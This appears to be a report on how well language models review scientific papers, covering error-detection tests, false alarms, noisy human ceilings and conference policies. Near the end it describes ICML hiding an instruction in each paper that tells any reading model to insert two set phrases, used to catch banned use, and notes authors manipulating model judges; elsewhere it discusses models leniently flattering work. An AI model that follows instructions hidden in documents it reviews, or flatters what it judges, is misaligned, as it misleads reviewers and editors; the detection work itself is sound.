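| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
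| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

With the short prompt, Gemini found about one error in nine. With the long prompt, it found half of the errors in machine learning papers, so it could find many errors that it didn't report when asked for an ordinary review. Similarly, Liu and Shah found in 2023 that GPT-4 did better when asked to look for errors than when asked to review a paper. A general prompt may therefore understate how many errors a model can find.

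Agents may not use tools even when the prompt encourages them to. Claude Code wrote programs to check numbers, which helped it find 91.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. It never downloaded the cited papers, although it could have, and found only 26.7% of the citation errors, such as a reference to a paper that had concluded the opposite. Skepthical, which is required to read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors.

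In machine learning, Claude Code found 60.0% of the citation errors and Skepthical found 53.3%, so compulsory reading gave no visible advantage. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that models already know the machine learning literature better than that of other fields. Most tests of AI reviewers use machine learning papers, and this result is a reason to expect them to perform worse in other fields.

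Skepthical's overall lead in astrophysics is less clear than it looks in the table. Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors, and GPT-5.5 found 68.9% with a shorter version of the long prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Mentions and false alarms

A tester has to decide what counts as finding a flaw. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) tested six models on papers with flawed figures. Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the part of the paper with the flaw, but only 3.25% correctly explained what was wrong with it. Counting every mention as a success would have made the models seem quite good at checking figures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 reviews that explained the flaw correctly.

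Testers also need to give reviewers an unaltered copy of each paper, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every planted flaw. SPECS and the test with psychology papers don't measure false objections, but Zubeldia and colleagues did. They judged less than 10% of most systems' objections to the unaltered papers to be clearly false. The exceptions were two small specialised models and, on the machine learning papers, all three general models with the long prompt, at 11.5% to 22.7%. On those papers, the long prompt helped the general models find more errors but also raised the proportion of their objections that were false.

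Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Among those raised by the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. But the researchers checked the mathematical objections with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may have made Skepthical look better than its competitors.

A model that recommends major revision or rejection for most of a set of published papers may be too harsh, but those verdicts alone don't prove that its objections are false. Many good papers go through major revision before publication, and published papers can still have serious flaws.

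### Finding a problem and judging its importance

Models from 2026 are good at finding errors that a reader can confirm within the paper, such as inconsistent numbers, faulty statistics or a mismatch with the code. The best of them also support their criticisms well. The models are worse at applying a field's standards and judging how much a problem matters.

The last weakness is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that models' criticisms were more significant than those of the best humans, because choosing five important problems is easier than deciding how serious each one is. The same scientists complained 46 times about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. They also agreed with each other least about significance.

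*PaperAnchor* (2026) shows that finding a problem is different from judging how serious it is. It planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 papers and had three Claude models review them. The reviews quoted wrong numbers, yet the five errors lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Removing all the experiments and tables lowered Opus's scores by only about 6 points and Sonnet's by about 2.5, and did not lower the scores from Haiku, the smallest of the three. A drop of 3.5 points could still affect a paper's rank if most papers had nearly the same score, but a paper without any evidence should lose far more than 6 points.

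Models may also give too much attention to less important parts of a paper. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that the latest models, unlike earlier ones, take most of their criticisms from the appendix. Human reviewers treat the appendix differently from the main text, but their reviews in this comparison covered other papers from other years. A serious error can also be in an appendix, so the location of a criticism is only a rough guide to its importance.

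There is less evidence on novelty. In written comments on the AAAI-26 reviews, the most frequent complaint was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty out of their test because it usually has no clear right answer. A tester could still plant some false claims of novelty. In the nap study, for example, the tester could delete a reference to an earlier experiment with the same design and add a claim that the design is new. A model could catch this only if it knew about the earlier experiment or searched for it. Claude Code's failure to look up cited papers suggests that a model with search tools might not use them. If a model doesn't object to a claim of novelty, that is therefore weak evidence that the claim is true, especially outside machine learning.

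## Deciding whether a gap lies in the model or in the test

A tester has to establish that there is a gap between two tasks before trying to explain it. If a model's summaries have an average rating of 3.3 out of 5, and the scores it gives papers have a rank correlation of 0.3 with human scores, the tester can't tell which task the model does better, because a rating and a correlation are on different scales.

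Many published tests lack the information needed to tell whether a gap lies in the model or in the test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence of the ability the test claims to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% included a comparison with humans, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

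### Three ways to compare tasks

A tester can compare the model's result with a person's on the same task, or with the best achievable result. The table shows both comparisons for an invented model.

| Task and measure | Model | One human | Best possible | Model ÷ human | Model ÷ best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, rated from 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Critiques, share of good criticisms | 60% | 50% | 100% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
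| Scores, correlation with the average of two reviewers | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.30 | 0.51 |

The ratings start at 1, so the ratios for summaries are calculated after subtracting 1 from each rating (giving 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0). The model is best at scoring and worst at summarising when compared with a human, but the order is reversed when it is compared with the best possible result. It looks good at scoring next to a human mainly because a single human scores so badly.

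Both methods depend on choices by the tester. A model can look better or worse depending on which human it is compared with, as happened with GPT-5.2's critiques. The best possible result can also be hard to determine, because experts often disagree about which criticisms are good. Even an excellent critique might therefore never get 100%.

A third method is to compare the harm that errors cause. Suppose that one summary in 20 contains a serious mistake and one criticism in ten is false. If an editor rejects papers on the basis of the summaries alone, a mistake could delay an author by months, whereas a false criticism might take 15 minutes to answer. Summarising is then the riskier task despite its lower error rate. If the editor also reads every paper, critiquing could be the riskier task. This comparison can help in deciding which task to give a model, but it doesn't show which task the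 model does better.

### The limit set by noisy human scores

The 0.51 in the table comes from the disagreement between human reviewers. Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one ICLR 2027 reviewer's rating and the average of two others. Even a judge who knew exactly how good each paper was could not match that average closely, because the average still contains a lot of personal opinion.

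To calculate the limit, suppose that each reviewer's score is the sum of a quality that all reviewers recognise and a personal error. Let *r* be the share of the variance in one reviewer's scores that comes from the shared quality, and set the total variance to 1.

1. Averaging two reviewers halves the variance of the errors, so the variance of their average is *r* + (1 − *r*)/2, or (1 + *r*)/2.
2. A third reviewer has only the shared quality in common with that average. The correlation between them is *r* / √((1 + *r*)/2).
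3. Setting this to 0.20 and solving for *r* gives about 0.15.
4. A perfect judge reports the shared quality without error. Its correlation with the average is √(2*r* / (1 + *r*)), which is 0.51.

For an average of *k* reviewers, the limit is

√(*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

which is the square root of the reliability formula used earlier for repeated runs. With *r* at 0.15, it gives these correlations:

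| Reviewers in the average | Another human reviewer | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.34 | 0.86 |

Some unimpressive correlations look much better when compared with the limit. In Guo's comparison on 99 papers, the single human's correlation of 0.23 implies a limit of about 0.55, so Claude Opus 5.5's correlation of 0.44 is roughly 80% of the limit. That percentage is very uncertain because the sample is small.

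The two columns are easy to confuse. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) compared scores for spoken fluency with the average of 80 raters. A perfect judge could have reached a correlation of 0.99 with that average, but a single trained rater reached only 0.62. Using 0.99 as the human standard would make almost any model look worse than people.

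A test can also make a model look too good. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with the average of 16 experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other. This comparison favours the model because averages are less noisy than individual scores. If those experts were as inconsistent as ICLR reviewers, the correlation between two of them would be 0.15, but a judge no better than one of them would have a correlation of 0.34 with the average.

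The limit also differs between conferences. Huang estimated from the agreement between committees at NeurIPS 2021 that *r* was between 0.26 and 0.32, which would raise the limit for two reviewers to between 0.64 and 0.70. An equally good model could therefore have a lower correlation at ICLR 2027 than at NeurIPS 2021 because the ICLR reviewers agreed less.

### When the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that reviewers make independent errors. If two reviewers both overrate confident writing, or one changes a score after reading the other's review, the formula treats their shared error as quality. A judge of the paper's real quality would then fall short of the calculated limit, while a model that shared the reviewers' bias could do better. The formula also assumes that reviewers are equally noisy on every paper. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the limit without that assumption.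 The formula is for Pearson correlations, but Guo's figures are rank correlations on a four-point scale, so 0.51 is approximate.

The assumption of one shared quality is harder to check and can fail badly. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The model's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, although each group was internally consistent. For coherence, the limits on correlation were 0.89 for the experts and 0.91 for the crowdworkers, so the model reached 64% of the limit with the experts and 3% with the crowdworkers.

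The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which news article the summary described but hardly at all on which system had written it, so they weren't random. The experts' ratings did differ between systems, and the experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did. Reviewers of papers could differ in a similar way if some cared mostly about novelty and others about rigour. A tester should therefore check what the human scores measure before correcting for noise.

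### Papers of nearly equal quality

Range restriction can also lower a correlation without any change in the judge. Suppose a judge ranks ten papers but swaps each pair of neighbours in the true order, putting the best paper second, the second-best first, and so on. Every paper is one place off, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − 60/990 = 0.94.

Now suppose a journal publishes only the best four papers and a tester uses only those. The judge makes the same mistakes as before, but the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.60. With only the best two papers, it would be −1.

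A test that uses only published articles, such as the one by Li and colleagues, can create a gap between scoring and summarising. The choice of articles affects scoring but not summarising, because checking whether a summary is accurate doesn't require papers of different quality.

A tester can also widen the range of scores, which can raise the correlation. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and language models rated how guarded 25 models were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 on 300 samples, which the researchers chose partly to spread out the scores. The correlation was 0.63 when the model ratings came from all 2,500 samples. The human ratings still covered only the 300, so the wider range may explain only part of the difference.

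If the papers in the full pool vary *u* times as much as those in the test, a standard correction for a correlation *c* is

*uc* / √(1 − *c*² + *u*²*c*²)

For example, a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.53 if the full pool is twice as varied. This assumes that the judge's errors are as large on the missing papers as on the tested ones. A model might be much worse at judging weak papers, and the only way to find out is to include some in the test.

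Comparing models with humans on the same papers reduces this problem, because a narrow range of paper quality lowers the humans' correlations too. The limit that noisy scores place on correlations also has to be estimated from those papers, since reviewers agree more when papers differ more in quality.

### Unequal conditions

Giving a model only part of a paper probably hurts its performance on some tasks more than others. A model that hasn't seen the methods can't criticise them properly, but the score it gives the paper may hardly change. In Guo's study, which cut long papers off at 60,000 bytes, restoring the full text left 67 of 68 ratings unchanged. But that cut-off keeps most of a typical paper, so it is a much milder test than giving the model only the introduction and conclusion.

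*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) tested shorter excerpts. On average, the models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.34 with each other and 0.22 with the reviewers' scores. The models agreed with each other most when given only the title and summary, perhaps because their scores all depended on the same few clues. Agreement between models is therefore not good evidence that an excerpt is enough.

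The model also has to get a similar amount of help on each task. The staged system from AAAI-26 found many more planted flaws than a single prompt did, so comparing carefully prompted summaries with critiques from a one-line prompt would partly measure the difference in prompting.

Remembering papers can help a model with scoring in particular. Guo tested models on 60 paper titles, 15 from each of four groups. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised ten papers chosen for talks, eight posters, six rejected papers and four withdrawn ones. A model that recognises successful papers more often could use that recognition to predict decisions, even if it doesn't remember the decisions themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none of the 60, so memory could also distort comparisons between models. Having seen a paper's abstract would help a model with summarising rather than scoring.

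Tests of different tasks should also use the same model version. The most detailed count of overgeneralised summaries covers models up to early 2025, while the former editors who preferred a model's critiques to human ones were reading critiques by Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026. The difference between the two results could therefore come from progress between versions, rather than from models being better at critique than at summarising.

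### What an average hides

A model that gets 90 for summarising papers and 50 for scoring them has the same average as one that gets 70 for both. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) warns that a single score hides this kind of difference and proposes separate profiles for each use. Bean and colleagues also recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately.

A profile is useful only if its parts measure different things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For example, two tests of critique should rank models similarly. If a critique test based on word overlap agreed more with a summary test based on word overlap than with a critique test based on planted flaws, it would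 probably be measuring wording.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for separate abilities in AI models' scores on 12 benchmarks. In the 96 model configurations with complete results, one general factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. But several factors together predicted a model's score on a missing benchmark slightly better than one factor did, at least with the statistical methods that worked best. A general ability therefore seems to explain most of the differences between models, though a model's pattern of scores across benchmarks still contains some additional information.

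A strong general factor doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything, because correlations across models can't measure a gap within one model. If every model summarised papers much better than it scored them, but the models ranked in the same order on both tasks, the two tests could still correlate perfectly.

### Knowledge from outside the paper

If a gap remains in a fair test, it may be because the model lacks knowledge that the paper doesn't contain. A critique needs more of this knowledge than a summary does. This explanation fits the most common complaint in the study by Kim and colleagues, that models ignored what was normal in a field.

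Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 commented on novelty in 18% of its reviews, while later Claude versions did so in 46% to 83%. A change this large within months may reflect what the models were inclined to mention as well as what they knew. The counts don't show whether the comments on novelty were correct.

A tester could give the model the missing knowledge, such as the field's reporting standards and the most relevant earlier papers. If the model still made the same mistakes, or did just as badly at spotting errors that need no outside knowledge, lack of knowledge would not be the main cause.

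### Scales without a fixed meaning

A model may identify a paper's problems but use the rating scale inconsistently. In one of Guo's examples, four models reviewed a paper that had won an award at ICML 2026. All four found the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section, but rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

An unstable scale can also explain why successive versions of Claude Opus gave such different verdicts while ranking papers similarly. But percentiles also shift between versions. When Guo asked for percentiles without a rating, the median for the same papers was 65 with Opus 4.6 and 41 with Opus 5.5.

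If the model's only problem were how it uses the rating scale, it should already rank papers well, and showing it several papers with known scores should fix its ratings. Poor rankings on a varied set of papers would count against this explanation, if the human scores were reliable. Two GPT models failed to rank award-winning papers above ordinary submissions, which suggests that something else is wrong, although those papers came from different fields.

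### Training that rewards agreement

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer answers that agree with them or praise their work. Such training could make a model good at summarising papers, since a summary repeats their claims, but lenient when judging them. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written entirely by models gave much higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality, and that the models' scores barely rose as quality increased. The training could explain the high scores, but it doesn't so easily explain why they rose so little with quality, unless they were already close to the top of the scale.

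Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found similar leniency outside peer review. They had 11 models judge answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and other areas. Each model's acceptance rate was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share of answers that were correct. None of the answers came from a person the model might flatter, so it may have accepted whatever looked plausible.

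Several newer models are stricter than human reviewers, which is evidence against a general tendency to agree. Training could still explain their scores, since developers can also train models to be strict. A more direct test would be to tell a model in one conversation that the user wrote the paper, and in another that the user is an editor looking for weak submissions. If the scores didn't change, a tendency to please the user would be unlikely to explain them.

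### Producing and evaluating text as separate skills

The idea that models can write things they can't judge became known as the "generative AI paradox". West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that if a human and a model are equally good at producing something, the human will understand it better. For a task *t*, with *g* for performance at generating and *u* for performance at understanding, they wrote this as

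*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⇒ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > *ε*

where *ε* is a reasonably large margin. They tested understanding by having models choose the right answer from several options, and by asking them questions about text they had written. In the first test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both outperformed humans at writing answers but did worse at choosing them on 10 of 13 datasets.

When GPT-4 had to choose the correct summary of a news article, it was right every time if the alternatives were clearly unrelated, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate with the harder options, so this was a real weakness in the model. But the size of the gap between how well GPT-4 wrote summaries and how well it chose them depended on how difficult the researchers had made the choice.

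*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had three models answer 905 trivia questions and judge other models' answers to them. The last column shows roughly how accurate a judge would have been if it had accepted every answer, based on the other models' accuracy.

| Model | Its own answers correct | Its judgements correct | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
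| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 67% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 71% |

PaLM-2 did no better than a judge that accepted every answer, although it seems to be better at judging than at answering. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than such a judge. GPT-4's judgements were useful, but they were only 64% accurate for answers by Vicuna-13B, the weakest model, compared with 87% to 88% for answers by the others. The apparent gap between judging and answering therefore depended on whose answers the model judged.

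Later tests suggest that answering well and judging well are related skills. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by how well they answered questions and by how well they judged answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 on one set of questions and 0.97 on another. But GPT-4o provided the reference judgement for both rankings, and the researchers discarded more than half of the comparisons because GPT-4o changed its choice when the order of the answers changed. Without this step, the correlations were much lower.

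Lin and colleagues also found that models that answered better tended to judge better, but knowing the answer to a particular question did little to help a model judge another answer to it. When the researchers gave each model its own answer as a reference, the correlation between the two abilities rose by an average of 0.35. This suggests that models often have relevant knowledge but don't use it when judging.

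For simple facts, the gap is reversed. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern with old share prices and basketball scores. After the researchers changed a fact in the training data, the open models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If the same happens with scientific findings, a model could state the current view but fail to object to a paper that relies on an outdated one.

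Critique doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a reviewer has to both evaluate a paper and list its problems. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging a given answer from listing every acceptable one, which is more like recall than recognition. Similarly, a model might agree that the nap study has a problem with volunteers when someone points it out, but not mention it in its own review.

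The usual comparison between summarising and scoring changes two things at once. The model goes from producing text to evaluating it, and from reporting a paper's claims to judging their merit. Four tasks on the same papers would separate these changes:

| | Claims in the paper | Flaws in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Produce** | Write a summary | Find the flaws |
| **Evaluate** | Choose the accurate summary from two | Decide whether a given criticism is correct |

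People would have to do all four tasks too, because the tasks may not be equally difficult. If producing and evaluating were separate skills, the model's results relative to people's should differ mainly between the rows. A difference mainly between the columns would be evidence against that explanation and would suggest that the model has trouble with knowledge or standards from outside the paper. MMReview included three of the four tasks but measured them in different ways and had no human results for comparison.

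## Using model judgements in consequential decisions

A conference that knows how accurately a model scores papers still has to decide how to use the scores, because the same error rate can cause different amounts of harm. Errors do less harm if the scores only determine which papers an editor reads first than if the conference rejects every low-scoring paper unread.

### Why a judgement is riskier than a comment

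Suppose a model reviews the first nap study and wrongly objects that the authors never say how many words the students learned. If the objection is only a comment, it does little harm, because the authors can point to the sentence that gives the number. But if it lowers the score from 3 to 2, and the conference automatically rejects papers that score below 3, the paper is rejected and perhaps nobody ever learns why. A mistake in a summary can have the same effect, but a score makes it especially easy to act without reading the paper.

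A score also gives readers very little to check. In *PaperAnchor*, more than nine in ten reviews from every model quoted at least one of the planted wrong numbers. A reader of those reviews might notice that a quoted number was wrong, though quoting it doesn't show that the model had identified the error. Someone who only sorted the papers by score would have had almost no sign of the errors.

Models can also repeat one mistake across thousands of papers. A harsh human reviewer affects only a handful, and their authors can submit elsewhere. Suppose each conference has a one in four chance of wrongly rejecting a good paper. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that three in a row reject it is 1 in 64. But resubmitting won't help if all three rely on a model that always underrates the paper.

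Having each conference choose a different model would only partly solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models, found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

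Authors are badly placed to challenge a model's judgement. They usually don't know the prompt or the model version, and they can't see how the model scored other papers. If they run the paper through a model themselves and get a better score, that proves little, since scores can vary between runs. They could prompt the model to explain the score, but the explanation may not reflect what produced it.

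### When most alarms are false

Suppose a conference uses a model to flag papers with serious flaws, and 10 of 100 papers have one. The model flags 60% of the flawed papers but also 30% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| No serious flaw | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

Only 6 of the 33 flags are right, or 18%. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are nine times as many sound papers as flawed ones. In general, the share of flags that are right is

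*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of papers with a flaw, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. A test that pairs every flawed paper with an unaltered copy has a *p* of 0.5. In such a test, 67% of this model's flags would be right, so a conference that relied on the test would be in for an unpleasant surprise.

Whether 18% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged papers. If a person checks all 33, the false alarms take time but nobody loses a publication. If the conference rejects them automatically, it turns away 27 sound papers to stop six flawed ones. That would make sense only if publishing a flawed paper did more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Either way, four of the 67 papers without a flag are flawed, so the lack of a flag doesn't show that a paper is sound.

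Published error rates vary widely between models. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of reviews, with individual rates ranging from 17.5% to 100%. Those recommendations may be justified, but a model that makes them for every article can't help anyone choose between articles. Hamroun also planted one flaw in each article, and individual models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

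False alarms are also harder to measure than detections. A tester knows where a planted flaw is, but has to judge whether each of the model's other objections is wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of models to assess both detections and false alarms. For one astrophysics paper, a researcher checked 132 of the panel's verdicts on whether a review had found a planted error, and agreed with 127. The panel's verdicts on false objections were less reliable, and no human checked them.

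When flaws are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. In the example, raising the detection rate from 60% to 70% would increase the share of correct flags from 18% to 21%, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 30% to 20% would increase it to 25%.

### Official AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI-26 used an AI reviewer but did not automate decisions. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and didn't replace a human reviewer. The system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. The organisers inspected early results from 30% of the papers before running the rest.

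They then surveyed authors and committee members, a group that includes reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* gives these results, with neutral answers left out:

| Opinion of the AI review | Asked of | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was useful | Everyone | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| Such reviews will be useful in future | Everyone | 61.5% | 14.5% |
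| It found problems a human would have had difficulty catching | Committee | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It missed points a human would probably have caught | Committee | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my view of the paper | Committee | 13.8% | 55.6% |
| It raised important points that the human reviews left out | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

Respondents also rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest advantage was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. The AI reviews were rated 0.38 points worse on overemphasising minor issues.

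Respondents chose whether to take part, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. Only 2,009 of the 5,834 responses were about AI reviews, and 1,434 of those came from committee members. The committee had more than 28,000 members, so at most about 5% of them answered these questions. Respondents also knew which reviews were AI-written, which could have raised or lowered their ratings.

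Because every paper got an AI review, the pilot can't show whether the reviews made decisions better or worse. The reviews probably had some influence, since 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. Authors could reply to the AI review only if their paper reached the second phase. If their paper was rejected in the first phase, they saw the review when they received the decision, too late to point out a mistake.

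### Randomised experiments at ICML and ICLR

ICML 2026 did have a comparison group. Authors of 16,877 papers had agreed to the permissive policy, which allows some help from models but no judging. The organisers moved 1,686 of these papers, chosen at random, to the policy that banned models altogether. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, this hardly affected the outcome:

| | Models banned | Limited use allowed |
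|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Area chairs rated the reviews of papers under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. The average scores differed by 0.002 points (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071), and area chairs' ratings of review quality didn't differ either.

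The experiment doesn't show that reviewers can safely leave judgements to a model. Neither of the two policies it compared allowed that, and many reviewers didn't follow the policy they were given. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as drafting parts of the review or identifying the paper's strengths and weaknesses. These violations made the two groups more alike, which would tend to hide any effect of using models.

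The violations should also concern any conference whose main safeguard is that a person makes the decision. Reviewers blamed heavy workloads and unclear boundaries, and one admitted that a model may sometimes have led them to change their final judgement. Area chairs are closer to the decision than reviewers, but ICML gave them no specific guidance on models. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 46.9% had used a model, mostly to polish text or combine the reviewers' opinions.

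ICLR 2025 gave reviewers optional feedback from a language model on their own reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes the randomised study by Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026), which covered more than 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and blinded evaluators found them more informative, though that doesn't guarantee better decisions. This is a fairly safe use of a model because reviewers, who are expected to have read the paper, can reject bad suggestions.

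### Whether several models are safer than one

Acting only when several models agree reduces false alarms if the models sometimes make different mistakes. Suppose the conference in the false-alarm example adds a second model with the same error rates and looks only at papers that both models flag. If their errors are independent, it can expect 3.6 true alarms and 8.1 false ones, so 31% of the flags are right instead of 18%. If the models always make the same mistakes, it still gets six true alarms and 27 false ones, despite paying for a second model.

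Real models fall somewhere in between. Together, the eight that Mueller tested scored papers only about as well as two or three human reviewers. Even combined, their reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The models' shared errors persisted through rebuttal, discussion and the area chair's decision. Models that read each other's reviews gave more similar ratings, but those ratings were no closer to human ones (Newsroom America, *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer*, 2026).

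The weaknesses that the models missed are a less serious problem than they seem. In Kim and colleagues' study, one human reviewer made only about a quarter of another's criticisms, so Mueller's eight models could be doing rather well by jointly making more than half of the human criticisms. The two studies may count matches differently, and Mueller's measure gives no credit for valid problems that only the models raised.

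When nine models acted as area chairs, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions after reading AI reviews, compared with 5.8% after reading human reviews. This comparison unfairly favours the human reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions partly on them.

The evidence that models share errors is stronger, because it includes tests outside peer review. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. The panel was little or no better than its best member, and giving some judges more weight couldn't fix that. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a 2026 position paper, compared human and AI reviews of ICLR 2026 papers and also found that the AI reviews agreed with each other too much.

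Human discussion has a similar limitation. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* reports that the average scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion hardly brought the committees closer together. The human reviewers did, however, begin with more independent opinions.

Using several models together helps more with finding errors than with voting. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best single model, GPT-5.5, found 71 of 100 planted errors, while the general models together found 91, counting every error that at least one of them found. However, combining their lists also combines their false objections. In the example, flagging a paper whenever either of two independent models flags it would produce 8.4 true alarms and 45.9 false ones. A person therefore still has to check the combined list.

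Authors can also manipulate model judges, as *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* and Ananya's *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026) describe.

### What conferences and journals allow

Reviewers face very different rules depending on whom they review for. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* sorts the policies of 2025 and 2026 into four groups:

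| Rule for reviewers | Examples |
|---|---|
| No use of models | The computer vision conferences CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026 |
| Help with language only | *Nature*, *PNAS*, and conferences of the computing society ACM |
| Help with language and with understanding concepts or background | NeurIPS 2025 and the machine learning journal TMLR |
| No particular use banned, but reviewers must disclose any use | ICLR 2026 and COLM 2026, a conference on language models |

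Rules within a group differ too. The ACM conferences don't let reviewers enter any of a paper's content into a model, whereas *Nature* allows it if the tool is secure and not public. Research funders set their own rules for grant applications, so someone who reviews for several organisations has to check each one's rules. Under all the policies in the table, reviewers must form their own judgement and take responsibility for it, so passing on a model's verdict would break any of them.

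These rules cover what reviewers do, but organisers are also introducing models. TMLR is deploying an AI reviewer to assess whether papers are sound. EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, is testing several systems. Only the authors see the AI reviews, and only after they have replied to the human ones. NeurIPS 2026 is running a randomised experiment in which volunteers review without a model, with free use of one, or with structured help.

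ICML set a strict limit on errors when it enforced its ban. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper that told any model reading it to use two particular phrases, drawn at random from about 170,000. If both phrases appeared in the review, a person looked for an innocent explanation. The organisers designed the scheme so that the chance of even one false match in roughly 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. They identified 398 reviewers who had broken the ban and also had papers at the conference, and rejected 497 submissions as a result.

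Software that guesses from the style whether a model wrote a review falls far short of that standard. A detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest reviewers' work could lead to false accusations over some 500 reviews at a conference of this size. Because ICML was cautious, it caught few offenders. It flagged around 1.5% of reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of reviewers in the survey admitted to using a model.

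### The case for wider use

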